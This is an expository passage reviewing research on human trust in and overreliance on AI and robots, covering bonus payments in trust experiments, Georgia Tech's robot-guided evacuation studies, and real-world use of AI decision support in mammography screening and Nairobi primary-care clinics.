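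Other researchers have found no benefit from paying for accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for human raters, partly because earlier research had found that larger payments reduce overreliance. In that research, 114 people looked for the exit from large mazes with an AI's help and accepted fewer of its wrong answers when a correct answer was worth 50 cents than when it was worth 1 cent. In the bonus study, raters without AI help were 67.3% accurate with no bonus and 68.9% accurate with one. Raters with an AI that supplied search results and evidence were 73.3% accurate with no bonus and 72.4% accurate with one. Neither difference was significant, and the bonus did not reduce overreliance.

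In one experiment, participants overrelied on AI advice more when the stakes were higher. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose an invented bone disease in virtual creatures made of blocks. Each participant judged 40 "X-rays" alone, then again with recommendations from an AI, which was right about 28 of them. One group read that the disease was mild and that they would earn a £1.50 bonus, reduced if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, reduced if their accuracy fell below 90%.

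The high-stakes group took longer to decide with the AI but were no more accurate, and they made more mistakes on the images that the AI got wrong. The illustrative model predicts the opposite. The result is especially odd because always copying the AI would have given 70% accuracy, enough for part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. Johnson suggests that people found it hard to check their own judgements and deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this let them share the responsibility.

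The experiment is too small to establish whether higher stakes increase overreliance. Johnson analysed data from 52 people, and the groups differed in the size of the bonus, the accuracy they had to reach, and the description of the disease. The stakes also may not have felt different to participants, since both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5. The groups had the same median trust rating too, so the extra overreliance came without a detectable increase in reported trust.

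### Changing what the payment rewards

These mixed results concern how much people can earn for being right, but changing which behaviour earns the money can have a much larger effect. Holstein and colleagues showed 180 people up to 30 distorted pictures, each with an AI's guess at what it showed and a rough indication of the AI's confidence. For each picture, participants either accepted the guess or classified the picture themselves. They had five minutes for the whole task. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three payment schemes with the same maximum payout.

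| Scheme | Correct answer accepted from the AI | Correct answer after choosing to solve alone | Share of AI guesses accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 3p, or 9p when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The fixed bonus cut acceptance by about three-quarters, although participants saw the same AI. There is no reason to think the bonus made them trust the AI less. Ignoring effort, a participant who expected to get 60% of the pictures right alone would earn 3.6 pence per picture by solving them but at most 3 pence by accepting the AI's guess, so refusing its help made sense even for someone who trusted it completely.

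Some participants also chose to solve the picture alone but then entered the answer that the AI had just shown them. The rate was 45% with the fixed bonus and 17% under the standard scheme, and some participants said they did it for the money. Holstein and colleagues counted as reliance only cases where people accepted the AI's guess directly, so the figure of 13% understates how much participants used the AI.

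The targeted bonus was better at improving decisions. On pictures that people usually classified better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% under the standard scheme to 57.3%. But participants also accepted fewer of the AI's guesses on pictures where the AI was more accurate. Both bonuses interfere with measuring trust, because they pay people to act as if they distrusted the AI.

Kaur and colleagues tried out their framework on a published study of trip planning that had paid participants 20 pence for each accurate answer. They considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, to discourage people from copying it blindly. They decided against this because they wanted to measure how people rely on AI, and the bonus would have encouraged the behaviour they were measuring.

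### Paying people to report what they believe

Even when people are paid for accuracy, their decision to follow an AI's advice partly reflects how much they trust their own judgement. To measure only their opinion of the AI, researchers can ask them how likely it is to be right, and pay them so that they can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. One of the studies in Kaur's review used such a method, the Brier score, to get honest estimates of risk.

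Applied to trust, it would work as follows. A participant reports a probability q that the AI's answer is correct. The researcher then deducts an amount in proportion to (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong. If the participant really believes that the probability is p, the expected deduction is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The participant cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when q = p. Someone who thinks the AI is right 60% of the time expects to lose 0.24 of the maximum by saying 60%, and 0.28 by saying 80%. The method works only if participants understand it, so the researchers in Kaur's example explained the payment rule in a tutorial and tested participants on it before they began.

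An honestly reported probability measures the positive expectation in trust but not the willingness to be vulnerable, since a person can report it without handing over any decision. To measure willingness, researchers could adapt Bohnet and Zeckhauser's work on betrayal and ask participants for the lowest accuracy at which they would let the AI decide. In the illustrative model, the answer would be the threshold s − c/(G + L). Asking the same question about a human adviser would show whether people require higher accuracy from an AI than from a person.

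### Bonuses, losses and people's own money

For someone who weighs gains and losses equally, only the sum of G and L affects the threshold, so a 10-cent bonus has the same effect as a 5-cent bonus combined with a 5-cent penalty. Most people don't weigh them equally. Kaur and colleagues cite prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, according to which losses affect people more than gains of the same size. Penalties may therefore make an experiment feel riskier without costing the researchers more. But they can also discourage people from taking part, and they raise ethical concerns when participants depend on the income.

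Losing a bonus is still different from losing savings, because the participant leaves no poorer than they arrived. Even a penalty usually comes out of money the researchers have just provided, and senders in most trust games also risk money they were given. The £97 prize in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues was large for an online study, but someone who gives away part of a possible windfall isn't risking money they need for rent. Researchers could come somewhat closer to real vulnerability by having participants earn money in one task and then risk it in another.

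Vereschak and colleagues report that people may ignore a bonus that is too small, while one that is too large can pressure them and harm their motivation. They add that, according to economists, payment usually reduces random guessing unless the task is too complicated.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) accepts small bonuses, and even points in a game, as good enough for measuring trust when little is at stake, though it notes that participants know they will soon return to their normal lives. It warns against treating the result as evidence that people would trust the system with a serious decision. That seems right, because a person may risk 10 cents on a program's advice and still refuse to let it choose their medical treatment.

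### Can imaginary stakes replace real ones?

Researchers cannot put participants in real danger, so experiments on high-stakes decisions usually have to ask them to imagine the stakes. Vereschak and colleagues cite findings from experimental economics which suggest that, if a virtual environment is immersive enough, people may stop feeling that they are in an experiment and respond to risk more realistically.

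Points can also motivate people more than their cash value would suggest. In the game described in *Are we measuring trust correctly*, participants who saw a leaderboard began asking to play again without pay to improve their rank. Their rank gave them a stake at no cost to the researchers, but wanting a higher score is different from fearing an injury.

Participants know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them, however vivid the scene is. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. They recommend that researchers who use virtual stakes check how immersed and engaged participants were, and they consider it an open question how far such stakes can make participants feel vulnerable.

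In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), McKenna and co-authors sorted the vulnerabilities in many experiments into four categories and tested whether these helped explain the effects on trust. A model that compared the categories with each other gave no significant result, but a model that treated each category as a separate predictor gave a significant one. The second result does not show that one kind of vulnerability matters more than another. Testing that requires experiments that vary the kind of stake and keep the task the same, as in research on robot-guided escapes that compared a cash bonus with simulated survival.

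## Following a robot out of a building: simulated and staged emergencies

Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, three roboticists then at Georgia Tech, spent several years studying whether people follow a guide robot that has already guided them badly. They ran experiments in an online maze with a cash bonus, in a similar maze with simulated survival at stake, and in a real building with smoke and alarms. People behaved so differently in the three settings that the work is as useful for judging whether following a robot is a good measure of trust as it is for learning about trust in robots.

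### A maze with a dollar at stake

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited 106 people on Mechanical Turk for the first version of the experiment in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Participants used the arrow keys to find their way out of a maze laid out like an office. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The bonus was $1 for anyone who got out within 30 seconds, then fell steadily to zero at 90 seconds.

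The robot went straight to the exit for some participants, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it for others, and for the rest went to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. The second round used a new maze, and the robot behaved as it had in the first, though participants did not know that it would.

The researchers told everyone beforehand that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one, and about 50 cents without a robot. If p is the chance that the robot is good, using it earns about p dollars on average. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have used the robot only if they thought p was above one half, but it is hard to believe that a robot that has just failed is more likely to be good than bad.

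In the first round, 90 people chose the robot, and it failed 60 of them. Of those 60, 42 chose it again, a fall of 30%, while the share who said they had trusted it fell by 53%. It made no difference whether the robot had wandered or stopped.

Of the 42 people who went back to a failed robot, 20 did not say that they trusted it. The participants' comments suggest other reasons for going back. Fifteen of the 42 were curious, nine thought the robot still did better than they would alone, and six expected it to improve. Another six had not noticed that it performed badly. Leaving the robot was not always a sign of distrust either, since three of the five people who gave up a robot that had worked perfectly just wanted to try the maze themselves.

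Robinette and colleagues concluded that cash incentives may be "methodologically flawed" for studying trust when the risk is meant to be high. When they asked participants to rank their motives, only about half put money first. The rest split evenly between saving time and having fun.

### The same task as an emergency

The team then recruited another 129 people and presented the task as an emergency. It told them that the study was about how people leave buildings, asked them to act as they would in a real emergency, and offered no bonus. A countdown ran in the middle of the screen, and participants had to find the exit within 60 seconds to "survive".

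| | Cash bonus | Simulated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in round 1 | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after it guided well | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Chose it again after it failed | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Said they trusted it after it failed | 24 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Correlation of choice and reported trust, round 1 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of choice and reported trust, round 2 | 0.42 | 0.745 |

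Reported trust fell by 53% after a failure, as it had with the bonus, but this time the rate of following the robot fell by about 50%. The correlation of 0.745 between reported trust and choice comes from the second round of the survival version. The paper's abstract omits this detail, so a reader could easily take the figure for the result of the whole study.

Part of that correlation comes from pooling people who had a good robot with people who had a bad one, since the good robot was both trusted and used more. Among only the 60 people whom the robot failed, the published counts give a correlation of roughly 0.67 with survival at stake and 0.39 with the bonus, which is still a large gap. But in the first round, before people had seen the robot perform, the two versions had almost the same correlation, so the emergency did not make the choice a better sign of trust from the start.

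The odds do not explain it either. Participants in the survival version read that about half of people got out without a robot, so the robot was again worth using only if its chance of being good was above one half. The two versions most likely differ in participants' other motives. Someone who uses a bad robot out of curiosity loses at most a dollar in the bonus version, but in the emergency they fail at what the researchers asked them to take seriously.

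A less flattering explanation is that people told to act as if in an emergency play a consistent role. Someone playing an evacuee who has lost faith in the robot will walk away from it. Many participants wrote that they were unwilling to let a machine decide whether they survived, and some compared the task to getting a high score in a video game.

The comparison also has other weaknesses. The researchers ran the two versions as separate experiments and did not assign people to them at random. The emergency robot looked different, with waving arms and emergency signs. In the emergency version, people who followed the wandering robot ran out of time before it reached the exit, whereas in the bonus version they got out but received no money. With 60 people in each group, the difference between a 30% and a 50% fall is barely statistically significant.

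### From the screen to a smoke-filled corridor

In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, a review of their own experiments, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) describe a more realistic simulation that came next. A robot met the participant at the entrance of a virtual office building and led the way to a meeting room, sometimes by a needlessly roundabout route. An emergency then broke out, and the robot offered to guide the participant to an exit. People who had been led by the roundabout route were much less likely to accept and reported much less trust.

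In the same kind of simulation, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether the robot could regain people's trust after a mistake (*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*). An apology or a promise to do better worked if it came when the robot was asking people to trust it again, but not if it came straight after the mistake. Neither statement made the robot a better guide, so whether people followed it depended on persuasion as well as on its record.

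The team then moved the experiment to a real building, expecting the same result. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers did not tell the 42 volunteers, mostly college students, that the study was about emergencies. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room to fill out a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said that it had broken down.

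While each volunteer read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in the other direction and had exit signs.

Nearly everyone did as the robot indicated, but the published counts differ. The abstract of the original paper, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), reports that all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide badly. The 2018 review reports that 13 of 13 people followed a robot that had not failed, and that 27 of 29 "followed or stood by" one that had. These figures are consistent if the main experiment had 26 participants, 13 in each group, and the team then ran smaller exploratory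 studies in which 16 more people saw the robot fail. That would make 29 people who saw a failure and 42 in all.

Waiting beside a robot is different from following its directions. Robinette told the magazine R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit, one more than is consistent with the 2018 figures. The exceptions matter most in the exploratory study where the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two of the six people in that study squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. The abstract is accurate in saying that the majority did not leave the way they had come, but only a third followed the robot's directions.

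### Reporting trust after the fact

When the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant that they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think that participants worked out their answers from what they had done, and so do not read the answers as confirmation that following the robot measures trust.

If they are right, the agreement between the rating and the behaviour means very little, because the behaviour produced the rating. Participants in the maze could separate the two more easily, because they could agree that they had trusted the robot, disagree, or answer that trust was not involved in their decision. The team added the third answer because pilot participants felt that disagreeing would mean they actively distrusted the robot.

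Another of the team's experiments suggests that people readily see trust in acts that need not involve it. Wagner and colleagues had 128 people read short stories about decisions, only some of which involved trust by the researchers' definition. Readers agreed with the researchers 93% of the time when a story met that definition, but only 66% of the time when it did not. Many readers saw trust even in one kind of story where the main character had no control over the outcome.

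### Why the volunteers may have followed

The definition behind those stories can be used to check whether the staged fire involved trust. Under the researchers' definition, a choice involves trust when four conditions hold. First, the result of the trusting option depends on what the other party does. Second, the result of the safe option does not. Third, the person would rather be helped than go it alone, and would rather go it alone than be let down. Fourth, the person thinks help is likely enough. The bonus maze meets the third condition because it paid a dollar for a good robot, 50 cents for no robot and nothing for a bad one.

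It is not clear that participants in the building saw their situation this way. Several explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. For them, following the robot and going back to the entrance would end equally well, so they had nothing at stake in trusting the robot. They were also correct, since there was no fire, and it is a little unfair to say that they overtrusted it. But people followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic, so disbelief cannot be the whole explanation.

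Many participants did not notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that these people may not have realised they had a choice, so the situation would not have met their conditions. Yet everyone had come in through the marked doorway minutes earlier. According to research mentioned in Georgia Tech's account, people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favour of the entrance they know, which makes it somewhat more striking that so many followed the robot the other way. But the researchers had put the smoke in the corridor that led back to the entrance, and walking away from smoke is sensible with or without a robot. All 42 volunteers had the robot in front of them, so nobody knows how many would have gone the same way without it.

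Wagner and colleagues are most interested in another possibility, that stress narrows attention. Earlier research suggests that people in emergencies become passive and accept directions, and a frightened person may take the most obvious route without considering others. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the reports of feeling no danger. Some participants may have been frightened and others not, but the researchers would have needed a measure of arousal to tell them apart.

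Participants may also have been deferring to the experimenter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers told volunteers they were testing the robot's ability to guide people. A volunteer who had agreed to this and then saw the robot pointing down a corridor could reasonably assume that following it was still the task. An experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down, which gave them less reason to assume this, but there were only a few of them.

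The Georgia Tech researchers suggested instead that the robot itself became an authority figure. Wagner and colleagues describe a field study that gives this some support. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. Fifteen people recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They did not know they were in a study, so they were not trying to please a researcher. It would also be odd to say they trusted the robot.

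Some participants probably did trust the robot. A robot that is bad at finding a meeting room might still lead people to the fire exits, particularly if it has "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Most people remembered the earlier mistake but may have judged it irrelevant. The results from the dark room fit this account best. Once the robot's directions looked wrong during the emergency itself, people began to question them, and all six said afterwards that they would not trust it again. Six people are too few to settle whether trust was involved, and Wagner and colleagues leave the question "open to debate".

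The staged fire was more realistic than the maze because the robot was physically there, the smoke had a smell, and the emergency came as a surprise. In the maze, participants had to say on screen whether they wanted the robot, so they had to consider doing without it. The staged fire included no such question. This also made it more like a real emergency, but it removed the best evidence that participants were making a choice.

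### The limit on danger

Researchers cannot remove the doubt about danger by making the danger real, because ethics boards, which must approve research on people in the United States, do not allow it. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, explains why even a pretend emergency is hard to stage. People's stress responses, which strongly affect their decisions, start only if they believe they may be in danger. A convincing emergency could therefore make someone panic and get hurt, but the data from an unconvincing one are of doubtful value.

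Word that the fire is fake may also spread quickly on a university campus, so Wagner advises running the whole study within a few days and nights. He still argues that evacuation research needs real buildings and real robots, because a mistaken simplification could one day put evacuees at risk. He suggests trying many ideas in simulation and then testing the most promising few in physical experiments.

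His team's attempts to confirm simulations this way had what he calls "mixed results". In a simulation he reports, 75% of people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, if it had made no mistake and nobody was running the other way. This fell to 60% if the robot had made an earlier mistake, 45% if a crowd was heading the other way, and less than 12% if both happened. When a chain of robots pointed people from one to the next, only 27% followed even under the best conditions.

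The simulation also recorded where people walked. Some set off towards the robot's exit and then turned to join the crowd, a change of mind that a yes-or-no record of whether they followed the robot would miss. Wagner writes that people's movements often conflict with what they say about their own behaviour.

### Later evacuations, physical and virtual

The team has since repeated part of the 2016 study on a larger scale. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people who did not expect it. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed. Some participants had one robot guide and others had several, so the result shows no sign of the sharp drop in following that the chain of robots caused in the simulation.

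A companion paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), gives the procedure for 14 of these people. They received $50 and knew only that they would interact with a robot. The robot led each person to a cubicle and stayed in the room while they read. Four minutes later the alarm sounded, and the robot turned to the door and waved its arms towards it. Both exits had signs, and 12 of the 14 followed the robot. This confirms that people follow a guide robot during an alarm, but it doesn't show whether they would follow one that had made a mistake earlier, because this robot had made none on the way in. Each participant was also alone on the floor apart from the experimenters, so there was no crowd going the other way.

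Much of the newer work uses virtual reality. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered virtual copy of a physical evacuation study, with the same article to read, the same kind of alarm and a robot leading to a distant exit. Participants in the headset closely matched those in the building in the exit they chose, the time they took and their trust in the robot. This is encouraging for researchers who want to run cheap experiments, but the physical study used a staged alarm, not a real fire. If people in the building followed the robot because they felt safe or thought it was their job, people in the headset may have followed it for the same reasons.

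Comparisons without an emergency have had similar results. *Virtual reality check* found no detectable difference in reported trust, or in how close people came to a service robot, whether they met it in person, in a headset or on a screen. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to find one. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, published in September 2026, matches the two settings more closely. It uses a virtual copy of a real building and its security robots, and sets each participant's virtual walking speed to their measured real one. Other recent work has moved away from trust after failure. *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, a virtual evacuation study published in May 2026, compares how four robots in a corridor can make way for someone trying to get out.

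*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes the most direct attempt to rule out the rival explanations, a virtual-reality experiment with a gunman on a university campus. Participants first spend a few minutes in a peaceful building, where the robot tells them they can go anywhere and leave by any exit they see. This is meant to stop them from assuming that the simulation requires them to follow it. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before the shooting starts. It then gives a series of bad recommendations, ending with an attempt to lead the participant past nearby exits towards the gunman.

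Some participants instead get a robot that announces an emergency and switches itself off, to test what people do without guidance. The headset records where participants look, including whether they see the exits, and changes in their pupils and grip may indicate how frightened they are. Holbrook and colleagues say participants have so far taken the crisis seriously and behaved much as people did in the earlier physical studies.

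They are also adding a suit that stimulates the wearer's muscles and nerves, so that a simulated injury causes real pain, within whatever limit an ethics board accepts. Participants would then have a small reason to avoid a bad guide.

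## From short experiments to clinical and everyday use

Doctors already use AI advice on real patients, so medicine is a good place to compare how people treat AI in an experiment with how they treat it at work. This comparison is harder for emergency evacuations, because researchers can't set a building on fire to see whether people follow a robot out of it.

### What an experiment with dentists left out

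Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs with help from a program called DoctOral-AI. The specialists gave their own diagnosis before seeing the program's. They used two versions of the interface, one that showed all its supporting information at once and one that revealed it in steps. The average weight of advice was 0.10 with the first version and 0.14 with the second. Both are well below the 0.3 typical of advice-taking experiments, though the comparison is loose because a diagnosis is a category rather than a number.

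The interviews afterwards were more informative than the scores. One senior clinician, who would normally see the patient and consider braces, smoking and age, said, "We don't actually work this way." Participants also said they would use such a tool mainly for difficult cases, whereas in the experiment they judged one case after another and received advice on each. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that making many decisions without a break may by itself encourage overreliance.

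The missing patient history could increase or decrease reliance. A dentist who knows that a brace rubs against the sore has a reason to reject a program's classification of it as possible cancer. The same dentist may accept the classification more readily if the patient is a heavy smoker.

The program is also meant for remote areas and humanitarian missions with few specialists, so the people who tested it were not those most likely to depend on it. Turchi and colleagues suggest adding patient details to future test cases, even if the program can't use them. That would take little effort, but it would not reproduce the pace of a clinic or let dentists decide when to consult the program.

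### Beginners, alone, for about half an hour

The dental study recruited people who knew the task, but in 49 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed (59%), participants had no experience of either the task or the system. Researchers studied people individually in 81 papers and in pairs in the other two. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 39 (60%) gave participants feedback immediately. One study gave it after a day, and another after weeks.

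Participants interacted with the system for about 35 minutes on average. This figure appears in the survey's discussion of the 29 studies that lasted an hour or less, so it may not cover longer studies.

Such a design suits some questions, since someone trying a new app at home is also a beginner, alone, and unlikely to spend much more than half an hour on it. The situation is very different for a radiologist who has read mammograms for 15 years and will use the same software every working day. Raees and Papangelis similarly recommend testing the people who make the decisions in question.

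### Radiologists in the laboratory and at work

A laboratory study and a field study have examined similar work in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the laboratory study, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and a supposed AI suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

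Sánchez warns against applying these figures to practice. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of AI by 119 German radiologists, who screened 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently examined each woman's images. If either found something suspicious, a group of radiologists held a "consensus conference" to decide whether to call her back for tests. For every examination, each radiologist could choose software with or without AI. The published counts imply that they chose the AI for about 40% of readings.

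The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the warning.

Radiologists saw this warning on 2,233 examinations and accepted it on 1,077, or 48%. Of the accepted warnings, 541 led to the woman being called back and 204 to a diagnosis of cancer.

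The 48% does not show that radiologists are more sceptical at work than in the laboratory. Dratsch's team knew which suggestions were wrong, but nobody yet knows how many of the warnings rejected in the German study were wrong. Eisemann and colleagues expect to find out only after two to three years of follow-up. The German radiologists had also made up their own minds before they saw a warning. Accepting one committed them to little, because their colleagues would discuss the case before anyone called the woman back.

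The "normal" tags allow a closer comparison with laboratory work. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a flag as reassurance.

The German counts are weak evidence of the same effect. When at least one radiologist had used the AI, 5.2% of examinations tagged as normal still went to a consensus conference, about the same as the 5.1% when neither had. But radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the first group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the second. One would expect this if the tag made them a little less watchful. However, the comparison includes only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed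 from the start.

### Warnings in Nairobi clinics

A study of general medicine shows how much reliance can change while the advice stays broadly the same. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The clinics used AI Consult, a tool in which a language model checks a clinician's notes for mistakes. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

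In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and useful. The second version ran automatically and showed a red warning for serious concerns. Clinicians had to acknowledge the warning but could leave their decision unchanged.

Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others, it ran silently and logged the warnings it would have shown, which let Penda measure how often clinicians resolved the issue without seeing a warning.

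At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so showing the warnings made almost no difference. Penda's staff watched the clinicians work and found causes other than distrust of the AI. The software was slow, so warnings came late. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. A researcher who had only the percentages might have concluded that the clinicians distrusted the AI.

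Engineers made the tool faster and refined its instructions, colleagues coached each other, and managers told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician may have left a warning unresolved because they did not see it, did not read it, or disagreed with it. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with no concern. Most of the unresolved warnings therefore seem to have identified real problems, though the physicians often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error.

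### How the missing context changes reliance

Expertise usually makes people harder to mislead. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study of nine readers of brain scans. False alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share did not change among very experienced readers.

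But resisting advice can be a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted 66% of AI recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior trainees. When the professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. An expert may also accept good advice more readily than a beginner, because the expert can look at the area the AI has marked and see that the advice is right.

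Responsibility for harm can also raise or lower reliance on AI. Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow bad advice, and for disregarding available information if they reject good advice. Fear of being blamed for a misdiagnosis would lower reliance, while fear of being blamed for ignoring advice would raise it, particularly if the software records rejected warnings. Participants in an experiment face neither risk.

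A heavy workload makes it tempting to accept recommendations without checking them, and also to dismiss warnings without reading them. Wong and colleagues note that doctors override many medication warnings when these are frequent and often irrelevant, a problem known as alert fatigue. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes an independent test of the same program in which about 88% of alerts were false alarms. Staff who ignored the alerts may have correctly judged the program unreliable, or they may have been too busy to look.

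Colleagues affect reliance in ways that experiments on individuals cannot measure. Penda chose respected clinicians at each clinic to show others how to use the tool, which probably raised reliance. In Germany, radiologists knew that a second radiologist would examine the same images. They may have worried less about rejecting a warning because the other radiologist might still catch any cancer they missed.

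Feedback at work is slow and incomplete. A German radiologist who accepts an AI's warning can learn within weeks or months whether the woman had cancer, but one who rejects a warning may not learn for years that the AI was right. Radiologists who often reject correct warnings therefore get little sign that they should stop. Clinicians who never find out about an AI's errors may also go on relying on it, whereas participants in many experiments see the errors immediately and lose confidence in the AI.

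In general practice, clinicians may never learn from experience whether the advice helps. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that, in a later trial with more than 9,600 patients, Penda's tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In the earlier study, half of the clinicians with the tool handled fewer than 400 visits each.

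Habits that form over months could make people more dependent on AI or less. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. If their skills had declined, they would have more reason to rely on the AI even if their opinion of it hadn't improved. But the study only compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

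The Nairobi clinicians seem to have learned from their tool. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the group that saw the warnings, but not in the other group. Clinicians who make fewer mistakes have less advice to follow, so a simple count of changes made after warnings would wrongly suggest that they were relying on the tool less.

Most experiments also give participants advice whether they want it or not. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, consults an AI about the 20 hardest cases and accepts its advice in 15. The acceptance rate is 75%, but the doctor accepted the AI's advice in only 15% of all cases. An experiment that showed the same doctor advice on all 100 might find a lower acceptance rate, because the doctor would be confident about the easy cases, or a higher one, because the AI and the doctor would usually agree on them. Either way, the experiment's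 rate would not describe how the doctor uses the AI at work.

### Chatbots and agents in everyday use

Some experiments outside medicine now let people use a working AI more freely. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 people as they set up the security of a Windows computer with help from a chatbot, which they could ask anything. The chatbot gave good advice for three tasks, then was replaced without warning by a version trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were more suspicious when the advice contradicted what they already knew.

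The researchers logged what participants did on a virtual computer that belonged to the study, so a weak password on it put nobody at risk. Participants had no internet access to check the advice, and the instructions told them to finish tasks "based on the advice of the AI chatbot". The remark in the paper's title suggests that at least one person followed advice without believing it.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel*, instead used a more familiar setting, showing 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant inside a copy of a Reddit page. The assistant displayed either one function or three, and either explained its output or did not. Displaying three functions made people think it could do more things, but neither the number of functions nor the explanations reliably affected how trustworthy they found it. Participants saw the assistant only briefly,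 on a page that was not live, and the researchers collected ratings rather than measuring behaviour. The experiment therefore shows little about whether people would rely on such an assistant over weeks of browsing.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code or making purchases, could provide much longer records. Many agents ask for approval before they act, and some let users switch these requests off. How often people let an agent act without approval looks like a natural measure of delegation.

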